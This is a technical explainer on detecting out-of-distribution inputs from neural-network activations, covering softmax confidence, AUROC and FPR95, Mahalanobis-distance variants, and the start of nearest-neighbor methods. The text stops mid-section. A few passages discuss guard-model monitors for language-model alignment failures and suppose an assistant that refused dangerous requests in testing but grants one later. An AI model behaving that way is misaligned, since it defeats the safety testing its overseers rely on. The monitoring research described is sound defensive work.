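# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a network's activations with Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and energy scores

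## What the detectors measure and how they are graded

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs to a model that come from a different source than the data that defines "normal" for it. A classifier that sorts photos of skin conditions will eventually receive a photo of a disease absent from its training data, a badly blurred photo or a photo of a shoe, and it will still assign one of its labels. A detector flags such inputs so that a doctor or a second system can review them.

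Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is related to several older problems. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in anomaly detection back to 1969 and describe several fields that developed separately around much the same idea. Anomaly detection allows for some abnormal samples in the training data, novelty detection assumes clean training data with a single notion of normal, and open-set recognition requires a classifier to reject classes left out of its training. OOD detection covers the widest range of tasks and methods of the four.

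These detectors use the activations of an existing network. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the center of the in-distribution data, accounting for how widely that data spreads in each direction. Nearest-neighbor distance measures how far they are from those of the closest stored examples. Energy combines the network's final class scores into one number.

### Activations, logits and confidence

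A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting list is the layer's hidden activation, or feature vector. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Inputs that produce similar lists lie close together in this space, and the distance-based detectors rely on this.

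The last hidden layer of a classifier is its penultimate layer. The classifier turns the feature vector from this layer into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The largest probability is the classifier's softmax confidence. Language models end the same way, with one logit for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

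An ordinary classifier's probabilities always add up to one across its classes, with no option for "none of these". This is the simplest reason it can give a confident answer for an input that belongs to none of its classes. Training rewards it only for telling those classes apart, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In their example, a network that separates trucks from cars is given a picture of a dog. If the features that mark a truck happen to match something in the dog, the network outputs "truck" with high confidence.

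The exponential in softmax makes this worse by turning small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Such a network splits the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Once the scaled input is large enough, it stays in one region. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit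 and the rest widens without limit. With two classes, a gap of 5 already gives 99.3% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The only condition is that no two classes have the same slopes within a region, and such a match would be unlikely in a normally trained network.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, but experiments come close to what it predicts. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of the four ordinary networks in the test still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

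*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the softmax output and proves that, in ReLU classifiers, this class comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves far from the training data. This guarantee offers little help with an input such as a photograph of a dog, which is not extreme in that sense.

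### Naming the reference set

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a reference set, the collection of inputs whose activations define what counts as normal. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier papers had mostly not specified this set, and they supplied a definition. Roughly, a second source of data is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its inputs fall where the reference source has almost none. For example, a picture of a car is out-of-distribution for a collection of animal photographs. The label depends on which set is the reference. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, and treats each as out-of-distribution when the other is the reference set.

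Choosing a reference set is harder for language models because there are several plausible candidates. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, adjust it on a much smaller set of examples (post-training), and then test it on another set. A chemistry question in Welsh may be ordinary relative to the training text, unusual relative to the post-training examples and absent from the test set. Someone who wants to know whether the safety tests covered a given request needs the test data as the reference set, because a request can resemble the training data without resembling the test data.

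Truly out-of-distribution inputs are hard to find for existing guard models, which are language models that check conversations for harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) therefore built its own training set, modeled on typical safety data but deliberately missing several known kinds of failure, and trained new guard models and detectors on it. This allowed the researchers to claim that the omitted failures were new to the monitors.

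An input can also be unusual in its class or only in its appearance. In semantic shift, the class is new, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane and no available label is right. In covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label does not, as with a blurred photograph of a dog or a scan from another hospital's machine. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as in-distribution (ID) because a good classifier should still call it a dog, so they treat flagging it as a mistake. This report instead counts any picture from a different source than the reference set as OOD, whether its class or only its appearance has changed, and notes which benchmarks count altered pictures as normal.

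Benchmarks further divide unusual data into near-OOD, which closely resembles the reference data, and far-OOD, which hardly does. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), called data near if only its classes were new and far if its appearance was obviously different too. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. That rule doesn't work for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so diverse that nobody can say which new class is "close". Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This is a reasonable fix, but it makes the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD images partly true by construction for ImageNet.

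### Scores, thresholds and grades

An OOD detector gives each input a single number as its score and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Here a larger score always means a more unusual input, and we convert the signs of scores from papers that do the opposite. For example, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, flip the sign of their energy score so that ordinary inputs score high, and Li and colleagues do the same with the Mahalanobis distance. A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the detector flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it doesn't flag. Where a study grades a detector on catching harmful inputs instead, a miss is a harmful input that the detector doesn't flag.

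Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so researchers usually grade the ranking first. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6. The OOD input at 2.5 scores higher than two of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 3.5 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four. That puts 13 of the 16 possible pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.81. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than in-distribution ones. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, the RankFeat score had an AUROC of only 0.38 on the far-OOD data for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

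The second common grade is FPR95, which here means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The example has only four in-distribution inputs, so the threshold must accept all of them to reach 95%. It therefore sits just above 4, which also lets in the OOD inputs at 2.5 and 3.5, and the FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and which inputs count as positive varies from paper to paper. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the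 OOD inputs. In the toy example, both versions are 50%. If the 2.5 were 1.5, the first would still be 50%, but the second would be 75%, because the detector would have to flag 2, 3 and 4 to catch every OOD input.

So published FPR95 figures are not directly comparable. For softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9% and Liu and colleagues report 51.0%. They used different test images, but even on identical images the two percentages would measure different kinds of mistakes. AUROC is safer to compare across papers because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is flipped.

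AUROC is easier to misread than FPR95. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which anything above 0.9 is excellent. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.909 over six collections of OOD images, yet it missed about half of those images at the 95% threshold. AUROC and FPR95 can also rank two detectors in opposite orders. On photographs of textures, softmax confidence had a better AUROC than energy (0.885 against 0.852) but a worse FPR95 (59.3% against 52.8%). Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are in real use, although their rarity matters a good deal to whoever has to respond to the alarms.

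### The softmax baseline

Softmax confidence is the oldest of the standard detectors for deep classifiers and the baseline for the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP). The OOD score is the negative of the largest class probability, and computing it requires no stored data or extra training.

The baseline can work despite misplaced confidence because it needs only a difference in confidence between the two groups. The digit classifier's 91% average confidence on noise was unjustified, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, and the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90. The baseline performs poorly when the difference is small. In a task that labels words by part of speech, with newspaper text as the reference set, its AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blog posts, whose style is closer to newspaper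 prose.

Zhang and colleagues measured the baseline on four image collections:

| Reference set | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-100, the far-OOD images were harder to detect than the near-OOD ones, though they are supposed to be easier, so "near" and "far" describe the data and are only a loose guide to difficulty. Li and colleagues write that simple methods such as MSP still tend to match the state of the art. The benchmark partly supports this. With all thousand ImageNet classes, the best score that needs no retraining reached 0.782 on near-OOD images, barely above the baseline's 0.760. On far-OOD images the best reached 0.957, and the baseline was much lower.

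### Unusual, mistaken, or different

These grades all measure how well a detector tells whether an input is unusual relative to the reference set. People who install a detector often want to know instead whether the model will get the input wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems from the start, with separate tests. Their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabeled about 5% of the dataset's test images, all of which were in-distribution. Conversely, models still correctly label many blurry photos of dogs, even when the blur makes them unusual.

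Benchmarks tend to hide the difference between detecting unusual inputs and predicting errors. When all the unusual images belong to new classes, the classifier has no correct label to give, so every unusual input is also an error. A high AUROC on such a test cannot show whether the score tracks unusualness or error. Separating the two requires unusual inputs that the classifier could still label correctly, and whether the scores predict errors on those inputs has to be tested separately.

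Another question for language models is whether the model will behave differently on an input than it did on the reference set, which is separate from whether it will make a mistake. An assistant that refused dangerous requests throughout testing and then grants one has changed its behavior, even if every fact in its reply is correct, while one that repeats a familiar mistake on a familiar question has not. The 2026 guard-model benchmark deliberately links harm with unusualness by filling its seven test sets with kinds of failure that its training data left out. In daily use, an assistant also gets unusual requests that are harmless and harmful requests in ordinary wording.

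## Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, accounts for how much the reference data vary in each direction. A network's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a short step in a direction where the reference data barely vary can be more unusual than a long step in a direction where they vary a lot. Ordinary distance does not reflect this because it treats every direction alike.

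### Distance in units of spread

Suppose each input in a reference set produces two activations, which vary independently around a mean of zero with variances of 4 and 0.25. Their standard deviations are the square roots of these, 2 and 0.5. An input at (3, 0) is 3 units from the center, which is 1.5 standard deviations. An input at (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units from the center, but that is 3 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distances of these inputs are therefore 1.5 and 3, so the second is more unusual even though it is closer in ordinary distance.

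Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between activations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the center in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second point is farther because one activation is above its mean while the other is below, which is unusual for this pair.

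The covariance matrix Σ holds both the variances and the correlations, and the general formula uses its inverse:

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the input's feature vector and μ is the mean of the reference data. There is an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. Rotate the axes until the data no longer vary together along any two of them. These new axes are the principal components. If yᵢ is the input's offset from the mean along axis i, and λᵢ is the variance of the data along that axis, then

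d²(z) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … 

An axis with a variance of 0.01 therefore gets a hundred times the weight of an axis with a variance of 1. Detectors usually leave out the final square root, since it doesn't change the ranking.

### The 2018 detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for trained classifiers. A classifier's features tend to form one cluster per class, so a single center would be a poor description of them. Lee and colleagues gave each class its own center but used one covariance matrix for all classes. The basic method has four steps:

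1. Run the training images through the network and record their penultimate-layer feature vectors.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get its class mean, μₖ.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

The OOD score is therefore

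score(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Lee and colleagues justified this with Gaussian discriminant analysis, an older way to build a classifier. It models each class as a bell-shaped Gaussian cloud and assigns an input to the cloud most likely to have produced it. If all the clouds share one covariance matrix, the log-likelihood of z under class k is −½(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ), plus a constant. Multiplying this out gives three terms:

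- −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class
- μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is linear in z
- −½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ, which is a fixed number for each class

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class as its likelihood times its frequency, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. The term that every class shares cancels, leaving a softmax classifier in which class k has weights μₖᵀΣ⁻¹ and bias −½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ plus the log of the class frequency.

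Lee and colleagues suggested from this that the features of an ordinary softmax classifier might follow such Gaussian clouds. The derivation doesn't establish this, because features with quite different shapes can also lead to a softmax classifier. It is more useful for showing what the distance adds to softmax confidence. The canceled term depends on how far out the input lies, whatever its class, and the distance keeps this information, which is missing from the softmax probabilities.

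Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own softmax layer on three image datasets. This supports the choice of class means, but it is only weak evidence about whether each class's activations are Gaussian.

They then added two refinements. The first alters the input slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean, works out how the distance to it changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that shortens the distance. In their tests, this widened the gap between the scores of ordinary and unusual images. The second refinement computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum.

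They measured each part's contribution using a ResNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, as the OOD data. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that flattens the softmax probabilities and perturbs the input.

| Detector | OOD images caught when accepting 95% of ID images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
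| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With input perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The share of out-of-distribution inputs detected is 100% minus the FPR95. The plain Mahalanobis distance clearly beat softmax confidence but fell well short of ODIN, which it beat only with at least one of the refinements.

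### What the tuning added

The plain distance has no settings to tune, but the refinements require choosing the size of the perturbation and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues chose these using 1,000 validation images from each pair of in-distribution and OOD collections, so the detector that scored 96.4% was tuned on images of house numbers. In practice, nobody has a labeled sample of future unusual inputs.

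Lee and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the experiment, choosing the detector's settings with adversarial images instead of OOD images. Adversarial images are ordinary images with small changes that make the classifier err. With these settings the detector caught 75.8% of the house numbers instead of 96.4%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Some results barely changed, such as the share of scenery photographs caught with CIFAR-10 as the reference set, which went from 98.9% to 98.1%. ODIN's share of house numbers caught fell even more, from 86.6% to 40.3% with CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis detector still outperformed ODIN in every pairing.

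In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found a similar drop when they tested the detector on kinds of images that had not been used to tune it. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the detector's AUROC on images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 0.974 to 0.719.

So the tuning made the detector look better than it was, and later comparisons of the plain distance are less favorable. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper about a newer variant, tested the plain distance on a ResNet-18 with the six OOD collections that the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark pairs with each CIFAR dataset. The distance had an average AUROC of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.669 on CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence, the baseline it was meant to replace, did better on both, with 0.899 and 0.787.

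### Three premises

The detector assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes share the same covariance matrix, and that there is enough reference data to estimate and invert that matrix.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Gaussian assumption using the lengths (norms) of feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all points have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly average out. For SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024-dimensional features, they found that vectors sampled from the fitted Gaussians hardly varied in length, while the real feature vectors varied widely, both between and within classes. The real features also had many more extreme values along individual directions than a Gaussian would produce.

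By contrast, a vision transformer (ViT) trained with "augreg", a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularization, had features that looked close to Gaussian. On NINCO, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, cleaned of stray ImageNet objects, the Mahalanobis detector missed 31.3% of the images with the augreg network and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

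Müller and Hein also tested the assumption that all classes share the same covariance. They compared each class's variance with the shared variance over all possible directions and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3, another vision transformer, but only 0.05 for the augreg network. Taking the square root gives a typical difference of about 50% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the augreg network.

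The features of different classes probably form clusters of different shapes. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that a classifier's last layer computes each logit by multiplying the features by that class's weights, so the predicted class depends mostly on the direction of the feature vector. Each class therefore tends to spread outward from the origin along its own direction, like a spoke of a wheel. They trained a digit classifier with only two final features, and its classes formed such spokes, which one ellipse can't fit because they point in different directions.

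The third premise depends on how much data there is. The covariance matrix of a 512-dimensional feature vector has 131,328 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated variance in some directions is zero and the matrix has no inverse. With more examples an inverse exists, but it makes fresh inputs look farther away than they are. The examples used for the estimate have an average squared distance of 512 by construction. If the features are Gaussian, fresh inputs from the same source average about 1,050 when the covariance comes from 1,000 examples, and about 517 when it comes from 50,000.

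The CIFAR training sets have 50,000 images each, so this estimation error is minor there. It would be severe for a language model with feature vectors of several thousand entries and a reference set of a thousand test prompts. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-Dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* shows the same effect in simulations, where the fitted model tends to reject new samples from its own distribution. The error also sets a minimum distance below which the detector can't tell an OOD input from an ordinary one. This minimum depends on the number of dimensions and shrinks as the training sample grows.

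### Why it works anyway

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the detector did so well if its assumption that all classes have the same covariance was implausible. They rotated the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into principal components, then separated the nine with the most variance, which explained about 70% of the total, from the other 503.

A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine high-variance components, the same as with all 512. Using the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The low-variance components were more useful for detecting house numbers. Distance computed on those 503 gave an AUROC of 0.941, about the same as the full distance at 0.939, while the nine high-variance components gave 0.881 and ordinary distance gave 0.893.

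They suggest that the features of training images vary little along the 503 low-variance directions, while those of unusual images vary noticeably more. Dividing by the tiny variance then makes these deviations add a lot to the distance. The class means were unnecessary on this test, since Kamoi and Kobayashi got the same AUROC of 0.939 by fitting a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. They called this version the marginal Mahalanobis distance.

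The distance was originally justified through Gaussian discriminant analysis as a kind of classification confidence, but here the useful signal came from directions that the classifier barely uses. The distance and softmax-based scores therefore carry different information and should work well together. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to the marginal distance, the AUROC on TinyImageNet images rose from 0.741 to 0.863, with CIFAR-100 as the reference set and no tuning on the TinyImageNet images. An input can also score as very unusual because of features that have little effect on its label, and the classifier may still label it correctly.

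### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so they are far-OOD. Low-variance directions help much less with near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs. The OOD images lay farther out than the in-distribution ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups looked about the same in the rest. The detector sums over all directions, so the uninformative ones obscured the difference in the useful 120, and the AUROC was only 0.75. The marginal distance did worse still, at 0.53, barely better than chance.

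A simulation by Ren and colleagues isolates this problem. It has two classes in 1,024 dimensions that differ only in the first dimension, where their means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The OOD points are centered at −3 and 3 in that dimension and match the ordinary points in all the others. An OOD point at 3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45 across points. An ordinary point therefore often has a larger distance than an OOD point, and the AUROC was only 0.83.

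Their fix is to subtract the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class. If MDₖ is the squared distance to class k and MD₀ is the squared distance under this overall Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance matrix, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD(z) = minₖ [MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)]

In the 1,023 shared dimensions, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the first dimension, the overall Gaussian is much wider because it covers both classes. For an OOD point at 3, the subtraction reduces the squared distance in that dimension from 64 to about 55. The simulated AUROC rose to 1.0.

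The formula amounts to a likelihood ratio that compares how well the input fits its best-matching class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. This is meant to remove what the input has in common with all the training data and leave what is specific to a class.

The gains varied on real data. The table shows results from Ren and colleagues for networks trained from scratch. In the genomics task, the network classifies short stretches of DNA from ten types of bacteria and has to flag stretches from sixty others.

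| Reference set and OOD data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Genomics | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative distance beat the plain one in each case, but it beat softmax confidence by only a small margin. The improvement over the plain distance mostly disappeared for large pretrained networks that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on the reference set. They suggest that fine-tuning removes the shared, uninformative directions. Later work has applied the relative distance to text that a language model generates.

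In the genomics experiment, the plain distance also became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the classifier improved. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as test accuracy rose from 82.2% early in training to 85.7% later. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

However, the relative distance hardly changes when an input strays in a direction where the class Gaussians and the overall one agree, because the class distance and MD₀ grow by about the same amount. These directions include the low-variance ones that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detecting house numbers. This may explain why the relative distance sometimes does worse than the plain one. In tests by Müller and Hein over five OOD collections, an ImageNet ResNet-50 missed 62.5% of OOD images with the relative distance and 49.5% with the plain one. Across their 44 ImageNet models, the averages were close,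 at 41.8% for the relative distance and 42.5% for the plain one. On NINCO alone, where the images are near-OOD, the relative distance's miss rate was about 4.6 percentage points lower.

Another way to improve detection of near-OOD images is to adjust the covariance matrix. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), this raised the plain distance's average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798 and also improved the relative distance.

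Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal that separates OOD inputs in the low-variance directions, while Ren and colleagues found it in the high-variance ones. The type of OOD data explains part of the disagreement, but the network matters too. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the detector for several pretrained image networks using only some of the directions, taken from either the high-variance or the low-variance end. One vision transformer did best with mostly low-variance directions. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed almost all the directions.

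### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis detector works very well with some ImageNet models and poorly with others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein traced much of this difference to feature norms. With SwinV2-B, the score rose with the length of the feature vector for both in-distribution and OOD images. Many OOD images had short vectors, so they received low scores and passed as in-distribution. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the intervention changed only the vectors' length.

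This explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept images that should be easy to detect, such as a completely black picture or a single flat color. These images contain little variation and often cause only weak activations, so their feature vectors are short.

The remedy, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, takes one line. Divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

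ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The class means, covariance matrix and distances then come from these normalized vectors, which differ only in direction. Normalizing made the features closer to Gaussian and the class variances more similar for SwinV2-B and DeiT3. For SwinV2-B, the average squared difference between class variance and shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

At the 95% threshold, the ordinary images that the plain distance wrongly flagged came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and those that Mahalanobis++ wrongly flagged came from 728. If every image were equally likely to be flagged, the false alarms would come from roughly 900 classes. The normalization in Mahalanobis++ therefore spread false alarms more evenly across classes, but some classes still had a disproportionate number.

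Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis++ on 44 ImageNet models with five OOD datasets. On average, it missed 34.9% of OOD images, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The best method that doesn't use Mahalanobis distance missed 41.9%, softmax confidence 52.7% and energy 53.0%. For SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ reduced the share missed from 41.6% to 26.7%. They also ran 17 tests with artificial images such as noise and flat colors, and counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained on captioned images, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with either model.

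Normalization made detection worse for three of the 44 models. Two were augreg transformers, where the share missed rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. This fits the diagnosis, since the feature norms of the two transformers were already well behaved and normalization had little to correct. The third was a standard ResNet-50, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalization also helped with CIFAR-100 as the reference set, where the average share missed over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. The gain was uneven, and for one of the eight, a ResNet-34, the share only fell from 76.6% to 74.5%.

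Discarding the norm entirely is only one option. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by its length raised to an adjustable power β:

z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and gives the plain Mahalanobis distance, while β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, a vector of length 16 shrinks to length 4 and a vector of length 4 shrinks to length 2, so their lengths still differ, but by less. The best β varied considerably between networks. Janiak and colleagues choose it using a measure of how the features spread around each point and within each class, and report that it usually beats both β = 0 and β = 1. This measure uses only in-distribution data, so the method needs no sample of OOD images, unlike the tuning in the 2018 detector.

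### MahaVar and the state of the method in 2026

All of these variants keep only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon's MahaVar, a preprint from 2026, also uses the distances to the other classes. They noticed that an ordinary input typically lies close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. An unusual input tends to lie fairly far from every class mean, with no clear favorite. The distances of an ordinary input therefore have a higher variance across classes. MahaVar starts from the Mahalanobis++ distances dₖ and subtracts a multiple of this variance:

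score(z) = minₖ dₖ − α · Varₖ(dₖ)

Suppose an ordinary input has squared distances of 1, 9 and 9 to three class means, and an unusual one has 6, 9 and 9. Their smallest squared distances differ by 5. The variances of the squared distances are about 14.2 for the ordinary input and 2 for the unusual one. Subtracting α = 0.1 times the variance from the smallest squared distance gives scores of about −0.4 and 5.8, which differ by about 6.2.

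Kim and Yoon link this to neural collapse, a pattern that other researchers observed in classifiers after long training. The features of each class shrink toward their mean, and the class means become equally far apart. Under idealized versions of these conditions, they prove that ordinary inputs have a higher variance than unusual inputs whose features point sufficiently far away from every class mean. Real networks only come close to these conditions. The vision transformer ViT-B can't have 1,000 class means exactly equally far apart, because that takes at least 999 dimensions and its features have 768. MahaVar's gain in AUROC over Mahalanobis++ was about 0.012 with ResNet-50 and with Swin-B, another vision transformer, but only 0.003 with ViT-B.

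The next table shows the share of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold in Kim and Yoon's tests. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) and five OOD collections, and the CIFAR figures come from a ResNet-18.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.4% | 51.3% | 79.9% |
| Energy | 70.2% | 39.8% | 78.3% |
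| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 62.9% | 66.5% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47.4% | 49.6% | 70.3% |
| MahaVar | 44.7% | 45.6% | 68.0% |

On ImageNet, normalization accounts for most of the improvement over the plain distance, and the variance term adds a little more. On CIFAR-10, the energy score missed fewer OOD images than any of the Mahalanobis methods. With ResNet-50 alone, several methods that rescale activations or logits did slightly better than MahaVar, but two such methods did far worse when Kim and Yoon tested them on transformers.

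Müller and Hein also tested the plain distance on the same six OOD collections, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. It missed 79.5% of the images, compared with 90.7% in the other paper. The two papers' softmax figures for this setup agree to within one percentage point, so the difference probably comes from the particular trained network or from how each team computed the distance.

MahaVar also brings back a hyperparameter to tune, α. Kim and Yoon chose it using a validation set of OOD images, and the best values ranged from 0.05 for ResNet-50 to 0.1 for Swin-B. At α = 0.2, the validation AUROC for ResNet-50 fell from 0.928 to 0.893. The risk from tuning is much smaller than in the 2018 detector because there is only one number to choose. A ratio-based version that needs no α did about as well as the tuned one on ResNet-50.

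Near-OOD images remain hard to detect for every version. Averaged over the three ImageNet networks, MahaVar missed 59.0% of the images in NINCO and 75.9% of those in SSB-Hard, the other near-OOD collection in the test. It missed 16.1% of the plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, which count as far-OOD.

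## Nearest-neighbor distance

A nearest-neighbor detector stores the activations of the reference inputs and measures how far a new input's activations are from the closest ones. An input counts as unusual if few reference inputs lie near it. Mahalanobis distance instead compares the new input with a summary of the reference set, the class means and a covariance matrix.

### Local and global distance

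Suppose the reference set forms two clusters in a plane, each with 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their centers are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), so the mean of the whole set is (5, 0), in the empty gap between them. Under a single Gaussian fitted to all the points, a new input at (5, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible score. An input at the center of either cluster gets 0.96, so the detector ranks the input in the gap as more ordinary.

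Nearest-neighbor distance reverses the order. The 50th-closest reference point is about 0.3 away from an input at a cluster's center and about 3.2 away from the input in the gap.

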